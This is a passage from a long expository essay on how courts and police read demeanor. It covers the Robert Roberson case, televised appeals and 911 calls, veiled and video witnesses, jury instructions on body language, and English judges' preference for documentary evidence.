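Robert Roberson's two-year-old daughter, Nikki, died in Texas in 2002. The Innocence Project, which helps prisoners challenge wrongful convictions, says that medical staff and police took his flat manner during her medical emergency as a reason to suspect him. A jury convicted him of murder in 2003, and he went to death row. He was diagnosed with autism only after the conviction, according to Davis Vanguard's *New Scientific Evidence Could Reopen Robert Roberson Death Penalty Case in Texas* (2026).

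Some autistic people show little emotion in their faces or voices even when they feel a great deal, and Levine lists them among the honest speakers who may make a poor impression. Observers have much less reason to interpret a father's blank expression as indifference if they know he is autistic. The people who judged Roberson did not know of any autism diagnosis.

The diagnosis may explain Roberson's manner, but it can't show how Nikki died. The prosecution's case depended on shaken baby syndrome, the theory that doctors can tell from certain internal injuries that a child was shaken violently. The Innocence Project calls the theory discredited and says undiagnosed pneumonia and dangerous prescription drugs probably killed Nikki. The state's lawyer says there was plenty of other evidence against Roberson. Brian Wharton, the lead detective, now believes Roberson is innocent and regrets helping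 to convict him.

Roberson's conviction is contested but still stands. In October 2025, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted his execution days before it was due and told the trial court to reconsider the evidence in light of another shaken-baby case, in which Andrew Roark had won a new trial. Roberson's lawyers filed written arguments in June 2026, but the state missed its deadline and asked for more time, the local radio station KTBB reported in *New development for death row inmate*. As of December 4, 2026, his lawyers were still trying to get dates for an evidentiary hearing, the station reported in *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing*.

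### Relatives who plead on television

Police often use televised appeals to seek information about a missing person. A killer may make one to avoid suspicion, according to *'If you could just come forward'* (2025). These appeals let researchers compare real and false grief when the stakes are high.

In *Cry Me a River* (2012), Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter collected 78 appeals for missing people from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Courts later convicted 35 of the speakers of involvement in the missing person's death. The researchers counted an appeal as deceptive only if the speaker was convicted and there was overwhelming evidence against them, such as the victim's blood or a confession they never retracted.

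Coders who did not know which appeals were sincere examined nearly 75,000 frames of video. The researchers expected killers to fail at imitating sadness and to let other emotions show. In grief, people raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. Someone faking grief may raise the whole eyebrow and look surprised.

The differences were clearest when speakers directly asked the missing person, the kidnapper or the public for help. Fifty-two speakers did this, and half of them were killers.

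| Feature of the direct appeal | Sincere relatives | Killers |
|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised around the eyes and forehead | 5 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Smiled or smirked | 6 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Average number of words | 48 | 22 |
| Share of tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5% | 14% |

A formula combining these four cues correctly classified 24 of the 26 sincere relatives and 23 of the 26 killers, an accuracy of 90 percent. If it worked equally well on new cases, it would be far more accurate than an ordinary observer. A verdict of "lie" would then have a likelihood ratio of about 11.5 and would raise a 10 percent probability of guilt to 56 percent.

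However, ten Brinke and Porter had recorded about 25 features of speech, face and body, then used the same 52 appeals to choose the cues and set their weights. The killers and the sincere relatives also differed in their relationship to the missing person. Fourteen of the 26 killers were pleading for a spouse or partner, while none of the sincere relatives were. Someone who had never watched the videos could have classified about 77 percent of the speakers correctly by calling only those who pleaded for a partner liars. The formula may therefore have partly distinguished partners from parents.

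Training based on the findings also seemed to work. After a one-day workshop, a group of psychologists improved from 46 to 81 percent accuracy. But the videos they judged showed the same people whose behavior the training was based on.

Ten Brinke and Porter had called for tests on larger and different samples. *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025) tested the cues on new cases as a registered report, a type of study whose plan a journal reviews before the results are known. Some of the cues appeared again and others did not. Overall, they predicted who was lying no better than chance, according to UBC's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, an article from ten Brinke's university. A detective who applied the four cues from the 2012 study to the new cases would therefore have been guessing, despite the published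 accuracy figure of 90 percent.

Even the original study gave little support to the usual advice about spotting liars. The killers did not look away significantly more than the sincere relatives. Microexpressions were about equally rare in both groups.

### Listening for guilt in emergency calls

A 911 call may give police their first impression of a future suspect. Gary Gauger sounded emotionally flat when he reported his parents' deaths, and he later gave a false confession before being exonerated. A jury wrongly convicted Sandra Ortiz of murdering her boyfriend after hearing evidence of her "calm tone" on a call.

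Thomas Perez falsely confessed to killing his father after a dispatcher thought he was rambling and seemed unconcerned. His father turned up alive days later. Even then, officers kept looking for another possible victim because of how Perez had behaved on the call.

Some American police officers take a course called "Is the Caller the Killer?", which is meant to teach them to recognize guilty callers. Opening the call with "hello" is one of its supposed signs of guilt. Bean and colleagues write that only one study supports the training, and that this study has methodological problems and reports unusually large effects. They cite five reports from 2019 to 2025 that failed to reproduce its findings. For example, the original researchers had linked urgency with honesty, but two of the five reports found no such link.

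Emergency calls might reveal more than laboratory lies because, as Markey and colleagues (2022) note, the lie is serious, emotions are strong and a killer who calls soon after the crime has little time to rehearse. In their sample of 82 homicide calls, deceptive callers tended to show more signs of emotion than honest callers. If the same is true of other calls, people who treat calmness as a sign of guilt are suspecting the wrong callers.

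Yet listeners do suspect calm callers. In four studies, Bean and colleagues had members of the public and police officers listen to real or simulated calls. Between 77 and 85 percent of participants mentioned the caller's emotion without being asked. Listeners were less suspicious of callers who seemed emotional and urgent, and more suspicious of those who seemed to be managing their image or controlling what they revealed. Police officers were also more suspicious of men than of women who read the same script, but members of the public were not.

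Those results alone can't show that calmness causes suspicion, because a listener who already distrusts a caller may also hear less emotion in the voice. But in a related experiment, the researchers kept the words the same and varied how much emotion the caller expressed. Police officers found the least emotional callers the most suspicious. The experiments didn't test whether people's suspicions were correct.

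### When an odd reaction justifies further inquiry

Exonerations prove that police and jurors sometimes misread grief, but not how often. Nobody counts the relatives whom police briefly suspected and then cleared, or the cases in which strange behavior led detectives to the real killer.

Case files may also leave out the role of demeanor. In a study of 460 innocent defendants, researchers identified eight reasons police first suspected them, including living near the crime and knowing the victim. The files did not cover demeanor thoroughly. Bean and colleagues suggest that officers may not realize that a person's manner influenced them, or may not want to admit it.

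A detective can reasonably follow up a hunch about someone's demeanor, because he needs much less evidence to ask another question than a jury needs to convict, and checking an alibi does little harm if the hunch is wrong. Some odd behavior also suggests that a person knows something about the crime, whatever emotion they show. Michael White, one of the killers in the 2012 study, made a tearful plea for his pregnant wife that convinced even her mother. Several days later, he led a search party to her body. His apparent knowledge of where to look was a much better reason to investigate him than anything about his grief.

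An odd reaction may be a reason to check someone's alibi sooner, but it is too weak to justify interrogating them coercively or dropping other leads. Officers can reduce the risk of misreading grief by recording what a person did, such as "sat still and gave short answers," instead of writing that the person seemed cold. If they record witnesses' accounts early, a court can see whether those accounts changed after the police settled on a suspect. Forensic examiners do not need to know how the suspect behaved. If detectives check their suspicion and find nothing, they should drop it instead of concluding that the suspect is clever.

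Leonetti proposes that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's demeanor unless it has some special relevance. Police could still follow up on an odd reaction. If they discover that the defendant's alibi was false, the prosecutor can prove that to the jury without mentioning that the defendant did not cry.

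## Deciding whether a witness must be seen: veils, masks, screens and video

A trial judge may have to decide how much of a witness the people in court will see. A niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes uncovered, hides most of the witness's face from everyone. A screen usually keeps the witness and the accused from seeing each other but gives the judge and jury a clear view of the witness. A video link shows the witness's face on a monitor, often without the hands or the rest of the room.

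Judges and lawyers give five main reasons for wanting to see a witness. Only the first, detecting lies, depends on demeanor being a good guide to honesty.

| Reason | What it requires | What might serve instead |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies | The judge or jury sees the witness's expression | Checking the testimony against other evidence |
| Establishing identity | Someone the court trusts sees the face once | A private check before the witness testifies |
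| Confronting an accuser | The witness testifies in front of the accused | A two-way video link, though courts disagree about this |
| Cross-examination | The lawyer sees how the witness takes a question | The witness's voice, pauses and answers |
| Public confidence | People can see that the trial is fair | An open hearing and published reasons |

Cross-examination comes closest to relying on the assumption behind lie detection, that demeanor reveals dishonesty. But a lawyer who sees a witness wince at a question doesn't need to know whether the wince means a lie. It is useful if it prompts a good follow-up question, because the jury can then judge the answer.

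### The right to face one's accuser

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court linked this right to demeanor in Mattox v. United States (1895), which Denault and Patterson (2020) quote in *Justice and Nonverbal Communication in a Post-pandemic World*. But in the same case, the Court let prosecutors read out the testimony of two witnesses from Mattox's first trial, because both had since died. Mattox had faced them and his lawyer had cross-examined them, but the second jury never saw them.

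Coy v. Iowa (1988) concerned a man accused of sexually assaulting two 13-year-old girls. The trial judge put a screen between him and the girls, so that he could see them dimly and they could not see him at all. Although the jury could still see the girls, the Supreme Court ruled that the screen violated his right to a face-to-face meeting with them. It reasoned that it is harder to lie about someone to his face than behind his back. Experiments on how well observers detect lies don't test this claim, because it is about how witnesses behave.

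The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S.* (2012) quotes an Ontario appeal judge's warning that eye contact with the accused may sometimes prevent a witness from giving as true an account as possible. A frightened child, for example, may leave out the worst part of what happened.

Two years after Coy, the US Supreme Court allowed an exception in Maryland v. Craig. A child could testify from another room with the lawyers present, while the judge, jury and defendant watched on closed-circuit television. The child could not see the defendant. The Court accepted this because the child still testified under oath, the defense could cross-examine her, and the jurors could watch her demeanor. But the trial judge first had to hear evidence and find that this particular child needed the protection because testifying in front of the defendant would traumatize her.

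Mississippi tried to do without a finding that a screen was necessary. A state law gave every child witness the right to a screen that hid the child from the defendant but not from the judge and jury. Because of that law, a trial judge let Jeffrey Pitts's four-year-old daughter testify behind a screen at his trial for sexually abusing her, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Mississippi statute mandating screening child witness from defendant violates right to confrontation* (2025). Mississippi's highest court upheld his conviction, holding that the law itself established that the screen was necessary, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains.

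In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (November 2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it left the state court to consider whether the mistake was serious enough to require a new trial. Some lawyers had doubted whether *Craig* was still good law after *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), which strengthened the right to cross-examine witnesses at trial. According to The Confrontation Blog's *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), the new ruling appears to reaffirm *Craig*, and the two older cases are compatible because *Crawford* requires witnesses to testify at trial, while *Craig* concerns how a few of them may do it.

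### Canada's test for face veils

A niqab raises a different problem, because the witness can see the accused but nobody can see her whole face. A woman known as N.S. said her cousin and uncle had sexually assaulted her. For religious reasons, she wanted to wear her niqab at the preliminary inquiry, a hearing before trial. The judge ordered her to remove it. He thought her belief was "not that strong," apparently because she had taken the veil off for her driver's license photo.

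In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada sent the case back to him with four questions to answer.

1. Would removing the niqab interfere with the witness's religious freedom? Her belief has to be sincere, but at this stage it does not matter how strong it is.
2. Would wearing it create a serious risk to a fair trial? If nobody disputes her evidence, it would not.
3. Is there a way to respect both rights? The majority mentioned closed-circuit television and a one-way screen, but doubted that either would satisfy N.S.'s religious obligations. Clearing the court of men would exclude the accused from his own trial.
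4. If not, would the benefits of removing the niqab outweigh the harm? The judge must consider the harm to the witness and the risk that other women who wear the niqab will stop reporting crimes.

The majority added that when the accused could lose his liberty and the case depends on the witness's credibility, the risk of a wrongful conviction favors removing the veil. Most sexual assault trials meet both conditions, so the test will often lead to an order to remove it.

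The answer to the second question rested on very little evidence. No expert had testified about whether seeing a face helps anyone detect lies, and the record contained only a four-page unpublished article suggesting that untrained people cannot do it. The majority decided that the traditional belief in the importance of seeing a witness's face was too deeply rooted to abandon without "compelling evidence." Chief Justice McLachlin pointed out that the Court had approved screens for child witnesses partly because the accused could still see the child. She also quoted a New Zealand judge who found it telling when a witness "becomes hesitant and starts looking at his feet," although looking away has almost no connection with lying.

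Two other judges, LeBel and Rothstein, would have banned the niqab throughout a criminal trial. They argued mainly that a trial is an act of communication with the public, and that a veiled witness cannot fully interact with the people in the courtroom. Experiments on lie detection cannot refute that argument. But the ban would apply even to a witness whose evidence nobody disputed, and the majority thought this would restrict her religious freedom for no good reason.

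Justice Abella dissented. She would have required a witness to uncover her face only when the face mattered to the case, as when her identity was in dispute. She accepted that demeanor is easier to assess when the whole face is visible, but called it "one part of an imprecise measuring tool of credibility." Courts already hear witnesses who speak through interpreters, testify by telephone or have faces partly paralyzed by a stroke. A jury can still see the eyes and gestures of a woman in a niqab and hear her voice and her answers.

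Abella argued that a believer may have no real choice about wearing a veil, even though a veil, unlike the effects of a stroke, can be removed. If the order makes N.S. withdraw her complaint, the court will neither see her face nor hear her evidence.

In The Queen v. D(R) (2013), an English case, the defendant wore a niqab. Judge Peter Murphy of Blackfriars Crown Court in London let her keep it on for most of her trial but ruled that she would have to remove it if she gave evidence. She could give evidence behind a screen that hid her from the public but not from the judge, jury and lawyers. Her identity had been much easier to establish, because a female police officer who had seen her face could confirm it.

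During the COVID-19 pandemic, some courts required witnesses to cover their faces. In United States v. Crittenden (2020), a federal judge in Georgia ruled that masks over the nose and mouth did not violate the right to confrontation. He reasoned that jurors could still hear a masked witness and see the eyes and body, much as Abella had argued about the niqab. Some other courts used transparent masks or face shields. A mask hides much of what a niqab hides, so a judge who trusts jurors to assess a masked witness needs some reason other than lie detection to make a witness remove her niqab. A court could still distinguish the two, since masks were temporary and usually applied to witnesses on both sides.

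### Experiments with veiled witnesses

Researchers have since tested the assumption for which the Canadian court had little evidence. In the experiment reported in *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, sixty women lied or told the truth on video about having witnessed a transgression. The researchers randomly assigned them to wear a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil. Ninety observers then tried to identify the liars. The observers relied more on what the women said when the women wore niqabs, but the veils did not significantly affect the observers' accuracy or how readily they believed the women. With so few observers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

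*Less is more?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) describes two studies that used the same three conditions, the first with 232 observers in Canada and the second with 291 in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. In both, observers were more accurate when the women wore either kind of veil than when they wore none. Pacific Standard reported that observers did no better than guessing when the women were unveiled.

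Covering the face can't fully explain the improvement, because accuracy also improved with the hijab, which leaves the whole face visible. Leach and colleagues suspected that the veils drew attention to the women's eyes, and the liars in their study tended to look away. Most other studies have found no such tendency, so this advantage may not extend to other witnesses. A commentary by WPSU (2016) suggests instead that veiled liars may have made less effort to seem truthful because they felt hidden. If so, the advantage could disappear in court, where lying witnesses have a strong incentive to seem truthful.

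These studies have other limits as a guide to trials. The observers watched recordings and could not question anyone, so the results do not show whether a niqab makes cross-examination harder. The women also had little to lose if nobody believed them, though this limit is less serious because studies of real suspects give little sign that high stakes make faces easy to read.

A less obvious problem is that observers who could see the women's faces were only guessing, so a veil could hardly make them less accurate. It might still do harm if a witness's expression would have revealed a lie. The experiments are therefore better evidence that seeing a face usually adds little than that a veil helps. A court applying the N.S. test today would have evidence against the belief that jurors need to see a face to detect lies, but not against the concern about cross-examination.

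Veils can also affect how favorably people see a witness. In an experiment led by Weyam Fahmy of Memorial University in Canada, people watched a video of a sexual assault victim's testimony. They found her more credible when she wore a hijab or niqab than when she wore neither. Covering her face made no significant difference. Lancaster University's *Women who wear Muslim garments in court are viewed as more credible* reports Fahmy's concern that this could affect a trial's fairness. A defendant might reasonably object to that advantage, but making the witness swap her niqab for a hijab would probably not remove it. Jurors who are hostile to Muslims might react differently from the people in the experiment.

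### What changes on video

Experiments have mostly found that video changes how much people like or believe a witness, but not how accurately they judge her. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Gail Goodman and her colleagues, children had a play session with a man they didn't know. About two weeks later they testified about it at mock trials, either in the courtroom or by closed-circuit television. Jurors found the children less believable on television but were no worse at telling accurate from inaccurate testimony. The younger children were also less suggestible when they testified by television, which supports the Ontario judge's doubts about making every witness face the accused.

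Those children were trying to remember what had happened, but in a 2001 study, Holly Orcutt, Goodman and colleagues asked some children to lie. Jurors did not detect the lies any better in open court than on television. In 2005, Sara Landström and colleagues found that observers viewed adult witnesses more favorably in person than on video, but were no better at spotting their lies.

A less favorable impression can matter a great deal even if accuracy stays the same. In 1999, the courts of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began holding most bail hearings for serious crimes by closed-circuit television. Shari Diamond and colleagues reported in 2010 that average bail then rose by about half for the affected offenses, but not in cases that judges continued to hear in person. The video image itself may not have caused the rise, because defendants were also in a different place from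 their lawyers, which made it harder for them to supply helpful facts during very short hearings.

Video can also discourage people from taking part in their own cases. In a 2015 study of American immigration courts, Ingrid Eagly found that detained people who appeared by video were more likely to be deported than those who appeared in person. People on video were less likely to have a lawyer or to apply to stay in the country, but judges did not reject their claims more often.

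Denault and Patterson oppose permanently replacing in-person trials with remote ones, although they agree that nonverbal signs of lying are weak. They argue that people use faces and bodies for much more than catching liars. Hand gestures, for example, help listeners understand an ambiguous answer, and a lawyer can see from a witness's puzzled look that a question was unclear. A camera that shows only the face may also make jurors pay more attention to features that have nothing to do with the evidence. Someone off camera may be coaching the witness, or the witness may be reading from notes.

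Courts can solve some of these problems by asking for a wider camera view, sending an official to sit with the witness, or giving defendants a private line to their lawyers. Others, such as a poor internet connection in the witness's home, are harder to solve. Much of the research on gestures and facial expressions comes from outside the courtroom, so it gives reasons for caution about remote trials but doesn't show that they produce worse verdicts.

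Courts kept some use of video after the pandemic. A 2022 law lets criminal courts in England and Wales use video links when a judge considers it in the interests of justice. American federal courts are stricter in civil trials, allowing a witness to testify from elsewhere only for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

In American criminal trials, the right to confrontation further limits video testimony. In People v. Jemison (2020), Michigan's highest court ruled that a forensic analyst should not have testified for the prosecution by two-way video over the defendant's objection. The defendant was entitled to have the analyst questioned in the courtroom, even though jurors were unlikely to learn much about the laboratory results from his facial expression.

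## Instructing a jury about demeanor

Before jurors decide a case, the judge tells them how to weigh the testimony. American judges usually adapt pattern instructions, which are ready-made texts for common situations. Most tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor but don't explain what it might mean.

### What judges tell jurors

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, includes "the witness's manner while testifying" in its November 2024 list of things jurors may consider. A Massachusetts instruction from 2009 lists a witness's "appearance and demeanor on the witness stand," frankness and apparent intelligence, and tells jurors to use their common sense and experience of life. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr quote both to show that courts encourage jurors to trust their instincts. Bennett (2015) objects that such instructions leave jurors to speculate about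 demeanor.

Georgia's pattern instruction also lets jurors infer criminal intent from "words, conduct, demeanor, motive, and other circumstances." Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr read this as inviting jurors to use the defendant's demeanor as evidence of guilt. His demeanor during the crime may be good evidence of what he intended, but his demeanor in court months later is much weaker evidence. A juror may not know which the judge means.

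English courts have given judges and jurors different advice. A judgment quoted in Pump Court Chambers' *Remote hearings and witness evidence* (2020) warns judges that giving significant weight to demeanor risks conclusions with "no rational basis." But the 2020 edition of the Crown Court Compendium, a guide for judges directing juries, suggested telling jurors not to take so many notes that they couldn't observe the witnesses' demeanor. *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) quotes this passage and another that told jurors to watch a recorded interview, not just read the transcript, so they could assess the witness's manner.

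Scotland's 2021 jury manual explicitly told jurors that they could consider witnesses' "body language," along with what the witnesses said and the other evidence. Model instructions in Canada and the Australian state of Victoria add a warning that appearances can be misleading. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held in E v R (2013) that judges do not always have to warn juries about demeanor. *At face value* criticizes this decision as inconsistent with the science.

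### What jurors said in 64 mock juries

Chalmers and colleagues recorded 863 members of the public deliberating in 64 mock juries in Scotland. Half of the juries watched a filmed assault trial and half watched a filmed rape trial. Actors performed both in the High Court in Edinburgh, and a real judge gave the standard directions, including the one about body language. In the assault case, a man accused of a stabbing outside a bar claimed self-defense. In the rape case, the accused said the woman, whom he had once dated, had consented. Each film lasted about an hour, and the juries had up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict.

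| What jurors discussed | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to lie | 29 | 27 |
| Agreement with other evidence | 19 | 31 |
| Amount of detail | 18 | 21 |
| Contradictions within an account | 17 | 12 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 |
| Nervousness | 15 | 12 |
| Emotion | 3 | 24 |
| Hesitation | 6 | 5 |

All 64 juries discussed what the witnesses said, and 54 also discussed how they said it. A jury counts in the table if even one juror raised the topic, so the 27 juries that discussed nervousness may include some where a juror only pointed out that honest witnesses get nervous too.

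Jurors often treated looking away as a sign of lying. One, who claimed to know about body language, doubted the accused in the rape trial because he "looked to the left quite a bit." Others distrusted witnesses who wrung their hands, licked their lips or strained their necks. One juror believed a witness began to lie when his hands started to move. The witnesses were actors following a script, so none of these movements could show who was telling the truth.

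All 32 rape juries saw the same performance by the complainant, who was visibly upset and at one point was asked whether she could continue. Some jurors believed her because she was upset, while others thought she was not upset enough or was acting. Hardly anyone commented on the relatively unemotional manner of the man who said he had been stabbed. Jurors seem to have expected a rape victim, but not an assault victim, to show distress.

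Chalmers and colleagues report that jurors occasionally challenged false claims about body language, but give no count. One juror said that his own fingers would be twitching if he had to testify. Another reminded the group that the judge had told them to allow for nerves. But jurors often didn't correct one another during deliberation, and in other juries people seemed to accept a false claim that was made confidently.

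The study cannot show that the judge's words caused jurors to discuss body language, because every jury heard the same direction about it. It also cannot show whether jurors would have behaved differently with a real defendant's liberty at stake. Thomas Ross, a senior Scottish lawyer, criticized the study in the press for relying on pretend jurors. Chalmers and Leverick reply in *The truth about jurors and body language* that they also found plenty of good practice. The participants were all eligible for real jury service, and some became so involved that they seemed to forget they were watching actors.

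Research on real jurors is more reassuring. In New Zealand, researchers interviewed 575 jurors from 48 criminal trials and found that most had assessed witnesses carefully, based on the content of the evidence. However, these jurors were describing their own reasoning, and people are poor at knowing what influenced their judgments of honesty. After an American jury wrongly convicted Ronald Cotton, jurors said that his facial expressions had influenced them.

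### Race and culture

When a judge tells jurors to use common sense about demeanor, the jurors have to rely on their own ideas of how an honest person behaves, and those ideas vary between cultures. The Advocate, a Canadian legal magazine, notes that some cultures consider eye contact disrespectful or intrusive in certain circumstances. In the international survey of beliefs about lying, people in Middle Eastern countries such as the United Arab Emirates were less likely to associate looking away with deception.

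A juror who applies the same test of demeanor to every witness can still disadvantage one group without meaning to. If, for example, 15 percent of honest witnesses from one culture avoid eye contact, compared with 45 percent from another, a juror who distrusts everyone who looks away will wrongly suspect honest witnesses from the second culture three times as often.

Some witnesses from minority groups are especially nervous because they expect others to judge them by a negative stereotype, and jurors may mistake that nervousness for dishonesty. Race can also distort people's judgment even of things they could measure. In one set of experiments, observers judged young Black men to be taller, heavier and more capable of causing harm than young white men of the same size. The experiments did not test judgments of honesty.

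Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr discuss Rachel Jeantel, a young Black woman who was the main prosecution witness at George Zimmerman's trial for killing Trayvon Martin. She was uncomfortable on the stand, and the defense used her discomfort to portray her as rude. Neither discomfort nor rudeness would make her account less likely to be true.

They also suspect that a stereotype of Latino men as drug dealers helped convict Carlos Ruiz, whose jurors had asked about his body language. That is possible, but the jury gave no reasons, and the evidence against Ruiz may have been stronger than the evidence against the woman it acquitted.

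### Comments on defendants who do not testify

American defendants have a right not to testify, and prosecutors may not ask jurors to hold their silence against them. But a silent defendant still sits in front of the jury throughout the trial. In four federal cases, prosecutors drew jurors' attention to very different kinds of behavior:

- Mendoza had stayed calm for two days.
- Pearson had seemed nervous.
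- Zemlyansky had cried when a witness identified his voice on a recording.
- Schuler had laughed during testimony.

A defendant who knows that prosecutors may use any of these against him has no safe way to behave. The appeal courts disapproved of all four comments but did not always give the defendant a new trial. The court reversed Schuler's conviction, but in Zemlyansky's case the court decided that the comment was not serious enough to require a new trial.

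The court in Mendoza's case called the comment an error but upheld his conviction, partly because jurors would have seen him anyway. This reasoning overlooks that the prosecutor encouraged jurors to interpret his calmness as a sign of guilt.

Some state courts are more permissive. Ohio's highest court has ruled that prosecutors may comment on a defendant's face and body because these are physical evidence. In State v. Barry (2015), a Washington case, the jury asked whether it could use the defendant's demeanor as evidence, though he had not testified. The judge replied that "evidence includes what you witness in the courtroom," and the state's highest court upheld the conviction.

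Other courts trust jurors to ignore a prosecutor's comment if the judge tells them to. In a Connecticut case, State v. John B. (2007), the judge told jurors that how the defendant appeared in court had "absolutely no bearing" on the issues. The appeal court upheld his conviction, partly because it considered the instruction particularly strong.

### Whether instructions change what jurors do

In three experiments, researchers asked participants to judge whether statements were true or false. They told some participants to ignore nonverbal behavior and gave others no advice. In the first experiment, they told a third group to concentrate on what the speakers said. Neither instruction made people more accurate.

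This result fits the earlier finding that liars give few useful signs and that observers already use most of them. It also fits the research on training, in which courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average. A judge's remarks about demeanor are much shorter than that.

An instruction that led jurors to give demeanor less weight could still improve verdicts, even if it made no one better at spotting lies. Suppose the other evidence makes it 20 percent likely that a witness is lying. A typical observer's impression that she is lying has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it should raise the probability only to 23 percent. A juror who treats the impression as if its ratio were 4 will raise the probability to 50 percent. Experiments in which people judge only a short statement can't measure this benefit, because participants have no other evidence to weigh.

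Jury experiments suggest that instruction may help. In a 2009 study by Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro, some mock jurors heard a judge or an expert explain that rape victims react in different ways. These jurors mentioned the complainant's emotional state less often than jurors who heard no explanation. When they did discuss it, they were more likely to suggest reasons she might seem calm.

An instruction can also have the unintended effect of making jurors doubt a witness. In a 2022 online experiment by Nitschke and colleagues, mock jurors who received an instruction about trauma found the complainant less credible, however much emotion she showed. The researchers suggest that the instruction left them unsure how to judge her, and therefore more skeptical. Participants only read about the case, so real jurors, who see the witness and then deliberate, might react differently.

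The Scottish juries showed how easily people disregard a judge's advice. The judge told them they could accept part of a witness's evidence and reject the rest, but when the complainant's partner in the assault trial admitted lying about seeing someone push him to the ground, many jurors doubted everything else she had said.

Telling jurors to concentrate on content may not be enough either. Some jurors in the rape trial thought the complainant's account was too detailed to be true. Others suspected she had made up a story to match her bruises, although agreement with physical evidence would normally support a witness. An instruction therefore has to tell jurors which features of the testimony to look at and why they matter.

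Chalmers and colleagues recommend that judges stop telling jurors to watch body language and instead explain why signs such as eye contact are unreliable. They cite research showing that jurors are more likely to follow an instruction if they know the reason for it, and that instructions work better at the start of a trial than at the end. By the end, jurors may already have settled on a version of events and may be interpreting the evidence to fit it.

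### Bennett's model instruction

Bennett's own instruction, set out in *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor*, follows much of this advice. He tells jurors that a less confident witness may be more accurate than a confident one, and that shifty eyes, grimaces, stammering and other mannerisms "are not necessarily correlated" with deception or error. He gives all his instructions before opening statements and gives each juror a written copy.

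By 2017, Bennett had used the instruction in every one of his jury trials since 2014, and no lawyer had objected. This shows that a court can use it. But he did not compare juries that heard the instruction with juries that didn't, so his experience can't show whether it changed their decisions.

The phrase "not necessarily" is also weaker than the evidence allows, because a juror could accept it and still think that shifty eyes usually mean a lie. It would be clearer to say that, in experiments, liars made as much eye contact as honest people. Jurors may also need to know about cultural differences to understand why an honest witness might look away, but the instruction doesn't mention them. It does contain a long warning about false memories. The trauma experiment suggests that such a warning might make jurors more suspicious of all witnesses, though nobody has shown that Bennett's wording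 does so.

### A rule against using the defendant's demeanor

Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr want to change the rules of evidence as well as the instructions. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already limits the use of a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it. They would add a Rule 404(c), which begins: "In a criminal case, the defendant's demeanor is not admissible against the defendant."

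Prosecutors could still use a defendant's appearance for purposes such as proving identity or physical ability. In a burglary case, for example, they could argue that the defendant looks strong enough to have broken down the door. Before trial, they would normally have to give written notice of how and why they planned to use such evidence. If the trial judge wrongly allowed the evidence, the appeal court would have to order a new trial, however small the mistake.

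Before the trial and again before deliberation, judges would tell jurors that the defendant's appearance is not evidence unless the judge says otherwise. They would also explain that assumptions based on people's looks are often wrong and can reflect stereotypes.

The proposal is less clear about defendants who testify. Its opening sentence seems to prevent prosecutors from arguing that a defendant looked as if he was lying. Yet Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr would allow that argument if the prosecution could show that his demeanor was relevant to whether he was lying at that moment, though they doubt that any prosecutor could. The rule protects only defendants, so jurors could still disbelieve an honest victim because she looked away.

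Telling jurors to ignore demeanor is unlikely to stop them from noticing it, and Chalmers and colleagues warn that doing so may draw their attention to it. The rule's limits on lawyers and judges are more promising, because they don't depend on jurors controlling their thoughts. A prosecutor could no longer tell jurors that a defendant's calmness shows guilt, and a judge could no longer give the answer that Ruiz's jury received. The automatic new trial would give both a strong reason to comply, but courts would have to retry some defendants whose guilt was clear from other evidence.

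### Jurors will watch anyway

The obvious objection to all these reforms is that jurors can see the people in front of them. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, wrote in 1923 that it was impossible to make jurors "mentally blind" to a defendant's behavior. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr accept that their rule would leave many uses of demeanor undetected. Some scholars have suggested hiding every witness from the jury, but jurors would still hear hesitation and emotion in witnesses' voices, and jurors who lip-read would miss part of the testimony.

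If judges didn't mention demeanor, jurors would rely on what they already believe about it. In the international survey, 72 percent of people thought that liars avoid eye contact. Jurors who hear nothing to the contrary have little reason to doubt this, especially if a lawyer has just asked them to recall how the witness behaved. Jurors will watch witnesses' demeanor anyway, which is a reason for judges to correct their beliefs.

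An instruction can be useful even if it doesn't persuade every juror. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr point out that a single juror can change the course of a deliberation. The Scottish juror could remind the others about nerves because the judge had mentioned them. If the judge had also explained that liars don't look away more than honest people, a juror could have used that to answer the man who distrusted the accused for looking to the left.

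## Finding facts without a jury: the English turn to documents and probability

Most English civil and family cases have no jury, so the judge decides the facts and, unlike jurors, has to give reasons. Over the past fifty years, senior English judges have increasingly argued that those reasons should rest on documents and probability, and much less on how a witness came across. They point out that honest witnesses can misremember and that demeanor is not a reliable sign of lying.

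### Bingham's essay and the judgments around it

In 1973 Justice MacKenna wrote that he doubted he could tell from a witness's manner or tone whether the witness was honest, and that he relied on such considerations "as little as I can help." He reasoned that a hesitant witness might be careful or might be making something up, and that one who looked at the ground might just be shy.

Lord Bingham quoted MacKenna with approval in "The Judge as Juror" (1985), an essay on how judges find facts. He added that foreign witnesses are even harder to read. A witness who gets angry when a lawyer calls him a liar may be blustering, or he may be honest and feel insulted. Bingham thought that relying on demeanor usually means attaching importance to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm." *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, a post on the family-law blog Suesspicious Minds, reproduces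 both passages.

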